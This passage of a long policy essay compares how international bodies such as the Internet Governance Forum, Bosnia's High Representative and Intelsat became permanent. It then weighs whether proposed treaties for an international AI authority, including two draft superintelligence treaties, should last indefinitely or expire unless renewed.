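The 2015 resolution also asked the Assembly to hold a high-level review meeting in 2025, according to a draft of that meeting's outcome document (United Nations, 2025). On 17 December 2025 the Assembly adopted the final text by consensus as Resolution 80/173 (WACC's *WSIS+20 Outcomes*). It makes the Forum a permanent forum of the United Nations (CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*). The Internet Society, which promotes an open internet, called the outcome a significant victory (Rosas (2025), in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder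 Governance and a Lasting IGF*).

The resolution provides for reviews every two years, but these cover progress towards the summit's goals, and the Forum is a small part of those goals. The Assembly's later Resolution 80/251 is unlikely to lead to a review of the Forum itself, because it excludes mandates that create institutions from its review of existing mandates.

Permanent status does not guarantee the Forum's funding. Voluntary contributions have covered most of its costs, and the Forum's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026) still describes its staff's work as a "Project to support the Internet Governance Forum". Losing a donor can cause the Forum nearly as much trouble as an expiry date did.

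### The High Representative in Bosnia

The Dayton peace agreement of 1995 ended the war in Bosnia and created a High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the settlement. Two years later, at a meeting in Bonn, the Peace Implementation Council, a group of 55 governments and organisations, endorsed the office's powers to impose laws and dismiss elected officials. High Representatives have since used these powers hundreds of times. On election night in October 2022, Christian Schmidt, a former German minister who held the post, used them to change the election law.

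Nobody intended foreigners to keep such powers for long. In 2006 the Council's Steering Board, its executive group, planned to close the office in June 2007. The board postponed the closure by a year, and in February 2008 it replaced the date with five objectives and two conditions:

1. Settle which state property belongs to the central government and which to lower levels.
2. Settle the ownership of military property.
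3. Complete the arbitration award on Brčko, a town that both sides had claimed.
4. Put public finances on a sound footing, including a permanent method for sharing out indirect taxes.
5. Entrench the rule of law.
6. First condition: sign an association agreement with the European Union, which Bosnia did in June 2008.
7. Second condition: obtain a positive assessment from the Steering Board that Bosnia fully complies with Dayton.

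The politicians who must meet these requirements include the leaders of Republika Srpska, the Serb-majority half of the country. They want the office closed, and their assembly has called for this. By the office's account, they also refuse to recognise court rulings on state property and have blocked changes to the tax shares for more than three years (RTV Slon's *OHR upozorava* (2026)). Meeting the requirements would close the office but would also require them to accept a stronger central state, which they seem to oppose even more, so the requirements keep the office open.

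In its report for April to October 2026, the office recorded no progress on them, according to 24 Chasa's *ООН удължи мандата на ЕУФОР в Босна и Херцеговина*. In the Security Council, Russia and China questioned the office's existence, as they have for years. In July 2021 they proposed a resolution to close it within a year, but only they voted for it.

The UN Security Council must renew the authorization of the EU's peacekeeping force in Bosnia every year, which gives Russia some leverage over the Office of the High Representative as well. In November 2021, Russia let the force continue only after other members removed references to the High Representative from the resolution.

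The office now has no permanent head. Schmidt resigned in mid-2026 under pressure from the Trump administration, 24 Chasa reported, and the American diplomat Louis Crishock became acting High Representative. On 14 July the Council failed for the third time to choose a successor (Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Vijeće za provođenje mira u BiH i dalje bez dogovora*). Washington and European governments still disagreed in October. Šajinović (2026) argues in *OHR ostao bez prvog čovjeka, ali pravi problem je mnogo veći* that without their joint support the next High Representative will have no real power either.

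After a later Steering Board meeting, Acting High Representative Louis Crishock said he would exercise the full mandate until there was consensus on a successor (N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*). The office's budget is close to €6 million, but about €700,000 is missing because some states have not paid (Mondo's *Izvještaj OHR-a pred Savjetom bezbjednosti UN* (2026)).

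Christopher Geidt, a member of the British House of Lords, has proposed appointing one last High Representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina, with a single task and a clear deadline (Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026)). The governments overseeing the office set deadlines in 2006 and 2007 but abandoned each one as it approached because the work was unfinished. If they adopted Geidt's proposal, they would have to explain why they would keep to a third deadline.

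### How permanence comes about

FATF's terms grew from one year to five and then eight, and the Forum's grew from five to ten. Each uneventful renewal made the next one look like a formality, and members who expect to renew a body have little reason to vote on it often. Koremenos's theory of learning, described in "How long a term should last", predicts the same pattern, since members who have seen how a body works need fewer chances to renegotiate. Longer terms alone cannot show whether members had learned that a body was worth keeping or had stopped asking whether it was.

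Meanwhile, others come to depend on the body. Governments wrote FATF's standards into their laws, banks designed their checks around its lists, and countries on the lists began reforms that only FATF could certify. Closing it would have left all of them with unfinished work. Similar dependence has grown around the High Representative. If that office closed, another authority would have to deal with its laws and unresolved property disputes.

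Not every temporary body becomes permanent. The UN administration in Cambodia closed in 1993 after organising elections, and such successes attract less notice than bodies that stay. The Security Council has renewed the force in Cyprus for six decades without making it permanent. The Council's permanent members have a reason to keep holding renewal votes, because they can make demands at each one.

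The removal of the end date is then the last vote at which doubters can sell their consent. A simple calculation shows what they should ask for it. Suppose they could win a concession worth c at every renewal, and that they value a concession 3 per cent less for each year they must wait. If terms last T years, giving up all later renewals costs them

c × 0.97ᵀ / (1 − 0.97ᵀ)

With yearly renewals that is about 32c. With eight-year terms like FATF's it is 3.6c, and with 25-year terms like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's only 0.9c. A state that can extract something every year should demand much more in return for permanence than one that must wait 25 years. If renewals have become so routine that c is close to zero, the doubters lose almost nothing by accepting permanence, which may be why nobody seems to have fought over FATF or the Forum.

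States that doubt whether a body or treaty should become permanent may agree in return for promises, but the value of those promises depends on how likely the other side is to keep them. After the vote, the doubters can no longer press for them by threatening to withhold renewal. FATF's ministers promised to meet every two years, which was easy to do and to check, and they have done so. In 1995, when states extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, the nuclear powers promised progress on disarmament that would take decades, with no date for most of it and no penalty for failing.

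## What proposals for an international AI authority say about its duration

No international AI authority exists as of late 2026, and governments have not started negotiating one. Researchers and campaigners have published several proposals since 2023. Two are complete draft treaties with articles on duration, review, amendment and withdrawal, and both would last indefinitely. The others deal mostly with when to revise the limits on AI, and much less with how long the authority should last.

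### International talks in late 2026

The United States and China, the two countries whose consent matters most, are discussing AI but have not agreed any limits on its development. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that in September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. In November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that it had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, reports that the two governments are setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and that Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

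On 20 November Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks includes this. An unwritten understanding has no term, review or exit procedure, so either president can drop it without notice. VOA also quoted Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

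The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025, a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss policy (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Neither can inspect or license anything. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussions on a common framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). He wants it in place next year, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments.

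In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but, as Stokel-Walker points out, did not help work out the details. Those details would have to include how long a slowdown lasts and who can end it.

### A halt run by the United States and China

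The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, thinks that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. Four of its researchers drafted a treaty to prevent that. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last for decades. Its limits depend on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

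- States ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that.
- Inspectors from the United States and from China must both approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, wherever it takes place.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.
- States stop research that would make general AI models more capable.
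- As a last resort, members may sabotage or bomb facilities to stop someone from building superintelligence.

An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints a director-general. The director-general heads a technical body that coordinates chip tracking and checks on training. Any change requires both governments' agreement, and either can veto the technical body's actions.

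The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues has unlimited duration under Article XV. Under Article XIV, the council convenes a conference of all parties every three years to review how the agreement is working. Scher and colleagues modelled these reviews on the five-yearly conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but shortened the interval because AI changes quickly. They add that three years may still be too long. The conference cannot act on its findings, since only the council can amend the agreement.

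A state may withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula common in arms-control treaties. The consequences are much harsher than in those treaties. During the 12 months, the state must surrender or disable all its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Afterwards, other members may still use force against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

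This would bind a small country far more tightly than the United States or China, because nobody could easily force either of them to hand over its data centres. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to put into practice, and mention that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the sanctions that followed. They suggest stronger measures for states that want them. Two governments could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or new chips could carry locks that need regular approval from several governments. The locks would act as a sunset clause for hardware. The agreement would continue indefinitely, but any one of those governments could stop another's chips by withholding its approval.

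### When the halt would end

The researchers want the agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Their possible conditions for lifting the limits include:

- a field of research on aligning AI with human interests that has succeeded for years;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models;
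- a cautious AI development project under global monitoring.

The proposal leaves open the exact conditions for lifting its limits, and Article XV mentions none. Lifting the limits would therefore require an amendment, which takes effect once the Executive Council reaches consensus. The United States and China could together end the halt for everyone, even if every other member objected. Either could also keep the halt in force, even if the other thought the danger had passed.

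Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage because short-term pressure is less likely to weaken the limits if both governments must agree. They also argue that a pause of, say, five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that leaders can shorten a long halt later. But shortening it depends on the same consensus. Someone must also judge when a condition such as "an established consensus" has been met, and such conditions can stay unmet for a long time, as happened with the objectives for closing the High Representative's office in Bosnia.

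### What deadlock would do to the halt

If Washington and Beijing stopped cooperating, the agreement would remain in force, but the body that runs it would still need decisions from both:

- The director-general serves four years, renewable once. Either government could block the next appointment, and the article on governance makes no provision for an acting head.
- The council must adopt the budget, and only its own members pay into it.
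- The director-general can change the computing limits at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.
- Either government's inspectors could refuse every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which would stop medium-sized training in all member states.

A permanent agreement would therefore contain several smaller renewal votes. The UN tribunals' residual mechanism has the same weakness in the appointment of its prosecutor.

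The ban on the largest training runs does not depend on any later vote, because each state takes on that duty directly. But a fixed limit becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, three years after the agreement took effect, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The restrictions on research are meant to slow that improvement. If three years under the agreement brought only eighteen months' worth of progress, the factor would be about five instead of 27.

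The technical body can propose a lower limit at any time, so members don't have to wait for the conference held every three years. But a government that wanted looser limits would only have to block the reduction. The treaty continues by default with the same limit, and the models that people can legally train under that limit keep getting better.

### A superintelligence agency without vetoes

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, carries a related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft has nearly the same limits on training, chips and research, but its governance is very different. It creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a yearly conference in which every party has a vote. A 15-member Executive Council takes most of the decisions. The Council has the same make-up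 as the UN Security Council, but no member has a veto.

Most council decisions need a simple majority. Appointing or recalling the director-general needs a two-thirds majority, as do exceptions to the limits for uses such as medical technology. The quorum is ten members, and only those present and voting count when the council changes the technical limits, so six votes could be enough to lower the limit on training. One hostile government could not by itself cause an emergency change to lapse after 30 days or leave the agency without a head.

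Such a government could, however, keep the agency in existence. This treaty also has unlimited duration, a review conference every three years and the same rules on withdrawal. It has no clause on dissolving the agency, so the parties would have to amend or end the treaty to do so. An amendment is considered only if a third of the parties support it, and it fails if any party votes against it. If the council recommends an amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. If the treaty had 190 parties and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of rejecting a given amendment, the chance that none would reject it would be 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 15 per cent. Under the general law of treaties, the parties can also end a treaty if all of them consent, which is no easier.

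In the US–China version, two governments can end the arrangement for everyone, whereas here any one of perhaps 190 could block its closure. Members need other ways to correct an agency that is very hard to close, and they have some in the majority votes on technical limits and the power to recall the director-general.

The two drafts also differ on what happens when the authority fails to answer a request. Under the agency's treaty, a planned run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP is approved if the agency does not respond to the report of it within 30 days. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice, and states can appeal against excessive delays. In the US–China version, training cannot start without written approval. An agency as short of money as the UN's peacekeeping missions were in 2026 might miss many deadlines, and under the 30-day rule the training would then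 go ahead.

Majority voting makes this draft less likely to deadlock than the other, but probably also harder to get signed. Scher and colleagues think that no agreement is viable without both the United States and China, and that both will expect disproportionate influence. In the 15-member council, each would have only one vote and could be outvoted.

### Proposals that leave duration open

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and adds its own, a conditional AI safety treaty with no central authority. States would agree on a computing threshold, and national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would audit any model above it. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the states would have to make sure that development paused. The institutes would also set and revise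 the threshold, in effect reviewing the treaty's main limit continuously.

The recommendations do not address the treaty's duration, amendment, withdrawal or dissolution. The legal presumption is that such treaties last indefinitely, so states that adopted these recommendations as they stand would make an open-ended commitment without having debated its duration.

The wording also leaves unclear what happens if the institutes disagree about a model. In one sentence, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that development stops while they are in doubt. In the next, development pauses if they determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that it continues until they make that finding. If the American institute cleared a model and the British one did not, the outcome would depend on which sentence the drafters followed.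 A pause also has no stated end, so whoever must be convinced decides how long it lasts.

An earlier proposal, a UN treaty drafted by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil in 2023, had a much lower limit. It would cap the computation used in training at 10²¹ FLOP, about a three-hundredth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and create an international organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler have since argued for revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months. If training became three times as efficient each year, a cap would have to be divided by three after a year to have the same effect, and by about 1.2 after two months.

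In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to ban superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges in 2024, through the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves detailed obligations to later agreements, called protocols, as the UN's 1992 climate convention does. Scholefield and colleagues report that this one lists nine possible protocols. It would prohibit AI development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available, with no fixed end date. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, legal scholars who also favour a framework convention, recommend listing the protocols at the outset with timelines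 for negotiating them. The convention would continue if negotiators missed those deadlines.

### Joint projects and the example of Intelsat

Several proposals would have governments build advanced AI together, so that no country or company does it alone. In a treaty drafted by the AI safety campaigner Tolga Bilge, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil proposed giving a Multinational AGI Consortium the sole right to train models above 10²⁴ FLOP. The framework convention also includes a joint laboratory, for models above a "tolerable" level of risk. Scholefield and colleagues reject such exemptions and would apply the same rules to an international laboratory as to anyone else.

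In the 2025 paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, recommend Intelsat as an example for a joint AI project. Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites, began under interim agreements with a scheduled renegotiation. MacAskill and Hadshar think this helped its founders start quickly, and that the United States could lead an AI project in a similar way while giving its partners a share.

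The interim agreements opened for signature in Washington in August 1964. The United States was well ahead of its partners in satellites and wanted a single system soon. European governments disliked the terms but found them easier to accept because they were temporary. Members had votes in proportion to their investment. The American member, a company called Comsat, managed the system and started with 61 per cent of the votes, and the agreements guaranteed that its share would stay above half. Major decisions needed a total vote at least 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's share. Comsat could therefore block any decision, but it needed about a third of its partners' votes to pass a major one.

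The interim agreement contained a timetable for replacing itself:

1. The governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969.
2. The American government had to call a conference within three months of the report.
3. The parties would try to have the permanent arrangements in force by 1 January 1970.

It also provided that the interim terms would remain in effect until the permanent ones replaced them. The conference opened in February 1969, governments could sign the definitive agreements from August 1971, and the agreements came into force in February 1973, more than three years after the target. Satellite services continued throughout. A strict end date in 1970 would have left the consortium without a legal basis in the middle of the talks. But continuing the interim terms disadvantaged the other members, since Comsat kept its majority and its management role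 while the talks went on.

The definitive agreements still reduced American control a good deal. Intelsat became an international organisation with its own legal personality and an assembly in which each member state had one vote. Votes on the board of governors were weighted by each member's use of the system and capped at 40 per cent for any one governor, so Comsat could no longer decide matters by itself. Comsat stayed on as manager under a six-year contract, and then the organisation's own director-general took over. The agreements had no end date, and Intelsat remained an intergovernmental body until its members privatised its satellites in 2001.

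The renegotiation worked partly because the United States still needed its partners. An international call requires an earth station at each end, so an American satellite system was of little use unless other countries connected to it. A state that led a joint AI project might be able to use the result alone. If it no longer needed its partners when the interim terms came up for replacement, it could refuse to change them, and under an agreement like Intelsat's the old terms would stay in force. Its partners would therefore have to secure what they wanted, such as access to the models or physical control of some of the chips, in the interim agreement.

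### The terms side by side

| Body or agreement | Main powers | Decision rule | Duration | Review | If members disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China coalition (Scher and colleagues) | Ban large training runs, monitor chips, restrict research | Consensus of the United States and China | Unlimited | Conference every three years | The halt continues, but emergency changes lapse after 30 days |
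| International Superintelligence Agency (If Anyone Builds It) | Almost the same | Majority of a 15-member council, and no objection from any party for amendments | Unlimited | Conference every three years | The treaty continues, and votes settle most technical questions |
| Conditional AI safety treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Audit models above a threshold, pause unsafe ones | Not specified | Not specified, so indefinite under general treaty law | National institutes revise the threshold | Not specified |
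| Intelsat, interim terms (1964–1973) | Own and run a satellite system | Votes by investment, with an American veto | Until permanent terms replace them | Report by 1969, then a conference | The interim terms continue |
| Intelsat, definitive terms (from 1973) | The same | Votes by use, with a 40 per cent ceiling | No end date | No scheduled renegotiation | The organisation continues |

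## Should an AI authority expire unless renewed

Both complete draft treaties for an AI authority would last indefinitely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a deadline instead. In his example, NATO's members and China cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI model, and the agreement ends after five years. In the meantime, a new organisation proposes conditions for raising the cap. If governments cannot agree on the conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

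The general argument for a deadline has four steps:

- An authority able to stop AI development would hold unusual power.
- Its founders cannot foresee how later governments and officials will use that power.
- Members rarely agree to end a body once it exists.
- The authority should therefore end unless members decide to keep it.

The conclusion follows from these premises only if closing a good authority by accident would do less damage than keeping a bad one, and the authority would really stop when its mandate ran out.

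### How much power the authority would hold

The US–China treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors watch large data centres around the clock. The two governments on the Executive Council could also gain the means to remotely switch off chips whose use they cannot verify. An international office would decide which AI research to prohibit, and nobody in a member state could then fund, publish or teach it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by comparison, can report a state for breaking nuclear rules but cannot shut down its reactors.

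Whoever captured such an authority could abuse it in ordinary ways. Its officials could approve a friendly company's training runs and delay a rival's application, or classify a critic's research as prohibited.

The fear is greater if the authority builds advanced AI itself. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a project that develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. If such systems improved fast enough, the project might gain so large a lead that it became a world government in practice. Forethought therefore favours, though only weakly, a project run by several governments under explicitly temporary rules that members would have to renegotiate after a set number of years.

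Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the tools in their treaty, but reply that going without the treaty is riskier. They argue that on the present course a private company would probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a good reason to create the authority, but it doesn't settle how long the authority should last, since an authority with an end date would also prevent that outcome while its mandate ran. If they are right, a lapse would be dangerous, because it would bring back the race that the treaty was meant to stop.

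Governments are so far discussing a much weaker kind of institution. In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. By the end of October, more than 30 leaders had backed a call for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). An institution of this kind could not stop anyone from training a model, so the argument that a powerful authority should expire hardly applies to it.

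### What the founders cannot foresee

The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is an interim arrangement that members must replace within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. Forethought wants the rules to be temporary because it thinks people will design a much better government for a world with AGI with more thought and AGI's help.

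Finke applies similar reasoning to a halt. He examined eight agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none listed conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. For AI, nobody can yet state such conditions with confidence. His partial model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem and left binding emissions cuts to a later protocol. Because AI moves faster than ozone depletion did, he would impose the limits at once and set the conditions for lifting them later. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, similarly treat a short pause as time to build the institutions that a long moratorium would need.

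Not knowing the future is a reason to revise the rules, though, and members can do that without ending the authority. But both complete drafts are very hard to amend. With a deadline, even members who like the existing rules need a new agreement, so they have a reason to accept changes. This seems to happen in Texas.

A more interesting objection to expiry is that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, Forethought, 2026) compares them to insurance, which a homeowner can buy only before lightning strikes the house. Suppose two powers have equal chances of winning an AI race worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If they dislike risk, both should prefer a certain 50, so they can agree to stop racing and share the benefits. Five years later, when the deal is up for renewal, one of them has a 90%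 chance of winning. Racing is now worth 90 to it on average, so it has little reason to renew a deal worth 50.

An end date would let the leading power leave without penalty just when the other power most needed the deal. This counts against expiry only to the extent that a permanent treaty could hold a strong state to a bargain it had come to regret, since the leader could also withdraw from a permanent treaty or cheat on it. The US–China draft tries to hold its parties to the deal with harsh terms for withdrawal, but those terms would probably not restrain the United States or China.

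### Whether members would ever close it

International bodies tend to outlast the consensus that created them, as the UN mission in Kosovo and the High Representative's office in Bosnia have.

Bodies with end dates, such as the UN peacekeeping force in Cyprus, tend to last too. In the Security Council, an end date has mattered most when one permanent member wanted a body gone and most other members did not.

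An AI authority with an end date would be most at risk from a single strong opponent, probably a state its inspectors had just caught breaking the rules, as Russia's vetoes on Syria and North Korea suggest. If inspectors found a secret training run in China or the United States a few months before a renewal vote, the government responsible could close the authority just by voting no or not agreeing to a text. Under a permanent mandate, it would have to expel the inspectors or withdraw, which everyone could see.

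The best reply is that embarrassment won't deter a great power willing to hide a training run. That may be true of a government already set on building superintelligence. It seems less true of one that is undecided, or divided between a cautious foreign ministry and an ambitious defence ministry, and that may be the kind of government a treaty can influence.

### A lapse when the danger is greatest

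Renewal is most likely to fail when the main powers distrust each other, which is also when each is most tempted to race. Finke considers accuracy the most important of his four criteria. He defines it as how well a condition tracks whether the risks have fallen, and he rates a fixed time limit low on it. A date chosen in 2027 has no connection with how dangerous AI will be in 2032.

Even a short lapse in an AI authority's mandate could matter. An H100, the Nvidia chip that the US–China draft uses as its unit of computing capacity, can perform 989 trillion operations a second. Running at a third of that speed, a data centre with 100,000 of them would take about five weeks to complete 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft's limit on training. The Security Council let the Western Sahara mandate lapse at the end of October 2026 and had not replaced it five weeks later.

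Supporters of expiry can answer that members would renew if they could see that the risk was high. Nuclear arms control only partly supports this. The United States and Russia capped their long-range nuclear weapons in New START, which ran for ten years from 2011 and allowed one extension of up to five. They extended it in early 2021, just before it would have ended. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Both governments had strong reason to fear nuclear war, yet they lost the limits when relations were very poor. The case is an imperfect test, because the treaty allowed no second extension and the two countries would have needed a new treaty to keep the limits.

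Members also have to agree on how large the danger is. American and Chinese officials may interpret the same test results differently, particularly if one side's companies stand to gain from a finding that the danger is small.

### Concessions at each renewal

A member that minds a lapse less than the others can demand concessions in return for its vote, as Russia did over aid to Syria. In an AI authority, such a member might ask for a higher training limit, an exemption for its military data centres, fewer inspectors, or something unrelated, such as lower tariffs. Small concessions would add up over successive renewals. If supporters had to accept a doubling of the limit each time, it would be 32 times its original level after the fifth renewal.

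The country ahead in AI would probably hold the most leverage, because it would expect to do best in a race. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States kept such a lead, it could threaten to let the authority lapse more credibly than China could, and both could do so more credibly than Kenya or Norway.

States also bargain this way over the budgets and appointments of permanent bodies, so removing the end date would take away only one of several occasions for extracting concessions. Some concessions may be worth making, as the changes to the coffee quotas were. If China overtook the United States, or India caught up with both, an AI authority that could not adjust might lose the state it most needed.

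New terms are a useful adjustment, rather than extortion, if they still limit dangerous development. A government can vote against renewal to seek either, so the vote doesn't show which one it is seeking.

### Preparing to race

Companies and governments would react to an expiry date before it arrived. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to end could use the final period to prepare, so members might have to restrict those preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. He also expects the renewal decision to attract organised lobbying.

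Companies could legally do much of the preparation for training a forbidden model before the limit ended. The US–China draft lets them keep large, monitored data centres to run existing models, and they could use the same chips for training once the limit ended. Finke reports that the fastest planned build for a gigawatt-scale data centre, which draws as much power as a city, takes 12 months, and that one frontier data centre was built in about four months. A company could start building a year before the deadline and be ready to train when the limit ended.

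The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the number and size of five powers' battleships. The limits would continue after 1936 unless one of the five gave two years' notice, which Japan did in December 1934. Britain ordered new battleships in July 1936 and laid down two of them on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty ended. Japan had been designing the much larger *Yamato* while the limits still applied, and began building it in November 1937.

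Preparation also makes a lapse more likely. Suppose preparing costs a company 5 units and a head start is worth 50 if the limits end. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of a lapse is above 10 per cent. If members are almost certain to renew, few companies will prepare. If the chance of a lapse is 30 per cent, many will, and they will then own expensive facilities that are worth more if the authority closes. They will lobby against renewal, which makes a lapse more likely and persuades other companies to prepare. Preparation might cost less than this example assumes, because a data centre can earn money running permitted models while its owner waits.

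Governments face the hold-up problem too. A state that expects to bargain over renewal in two years has a reason to keep its chip factories open until then.

The authority could limit stockpiling, as the US–China draft does by letting the Executive Council cap how many AI chips the world makes each year. Large data centres are also hard to hide, so members could see a rival's preparations and consider them when deciding how to vote. But seeing those preparations could just as easily convince a government to start its own. Permanent treaties with a withdrawal clause invite hedging too, though no one knows when a withdrawal will come, so everyone is less likely to be ready at the same moment.

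### Rebuilding inspection after a lapse

Inspection depends on an unbroken record. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and keeps over 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment and material, as Scher and colleagues note. If the cameras stop recording for some months, the earlier and later footage does not show what happened in between, and inspectors have to count everything again. AI chips are smaller and easier to move than nuclear reactors, so an AI authority that returned after a lapse might have to search for them all again.

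The Security Council's weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British bombing. The Council created a new inspectorate in 1999, but Iraq did not let it in until November 2002. Without inspectors, American and British intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons, and the mistake helped justify a war. If AI inspections lapsed, the United States and China might each overestimate what the other was building in secret.

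Scher and colleagues also warn that the longer AI advances before an agreement takes effect, the harder monitoring becomes, and that it might eventually become impossible. More capable models can do useful research on their own, which inspectors would find harder to spot than a large training run. If members allowed two years of unrestricted progress between an old authority and its successor, the successor could need more intrusive powers to achieve the same result. This weakens the case for expiry as a safeguard against an overbearing authority.

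Much of the capacity would survive a lapse, however. In the US–China draft, both governments keep their own inspectors, satellites and intelligence services and check on each other directly. If the agreement lapsed, they would lose the right of access to each other's data centres but keep their trained staff, who could return quickly if the governments reconciled within a few months.

### Applying the inequality

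The inequality from "What happens if members cannot agree: expiry or continuation" also applies to an AI authority, where V is the value of a good authority and H is the harm of a bad one. The earlier example assumed a 0.8 chance that a body is good, and a chance of deadlock of 0.1 for a good body and 0.4 for a bad one. The table varies these numbers.

| Assumptions | Expected harm avoided by expiry | Expected value lost through expiry | Expiry is better when |
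|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 0.2 × 0.4 × H = 0.08H | 0.8 × 0.1 × V = 0.08V | H is more than V |
| Deadlock cuts a good authority's chance of renewal to 0.7 | 0.08H | 0.8 × 0.3 × V = 0.24V | H is more than 3V |
| As in the row above, but the authority is as likely to be bad as good | 0.5 × 0.4 × H = 0.20H | 0.5 × 0.3 × V = 0.15V | H is more than 0.75V |
| A captured authority wins renewal nine times in ten | 0.2 × 0 × H = 0 | 0.08V | Never |
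| A captured authority wins renewal nine times in ten and also defeats every attempt to close it | 0.2 × 0.1 × H = 0.02H | 0.08V | H is more than 4V |

The last two rows concern an authority that has learned to influence its members, for instance by approving their companies' projects or threatening to expose their violations. If it loses one renewal in ten, and members would otherwise have voted to close it one time in ten, the end date makes closure no more likely. If it loses one renewal in ten but could defeat every motion to close it, the end date gives members a small chance of closing it that they would not otherwise have.

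All of these probabilities are invented. They illustrate which facts would settle the question, above all how often deadlock would close a good authority and whether a bad one could secure its own renewal. No past body resembles an AI authority closely enough for us to estimate either likelihood from its record.

The numbers also don't show whether H or V is larger, and people who study AI disagree deeply about that. Scher and colleagues fear human extinction, so for them V is enormous and even a small chance of an accidental lapse is too high. A reader who doubts this and worries more about governments tracking researchers and licensing ideas will put V low and H high, and can accept the same inequality but reach the opposite conclusion.

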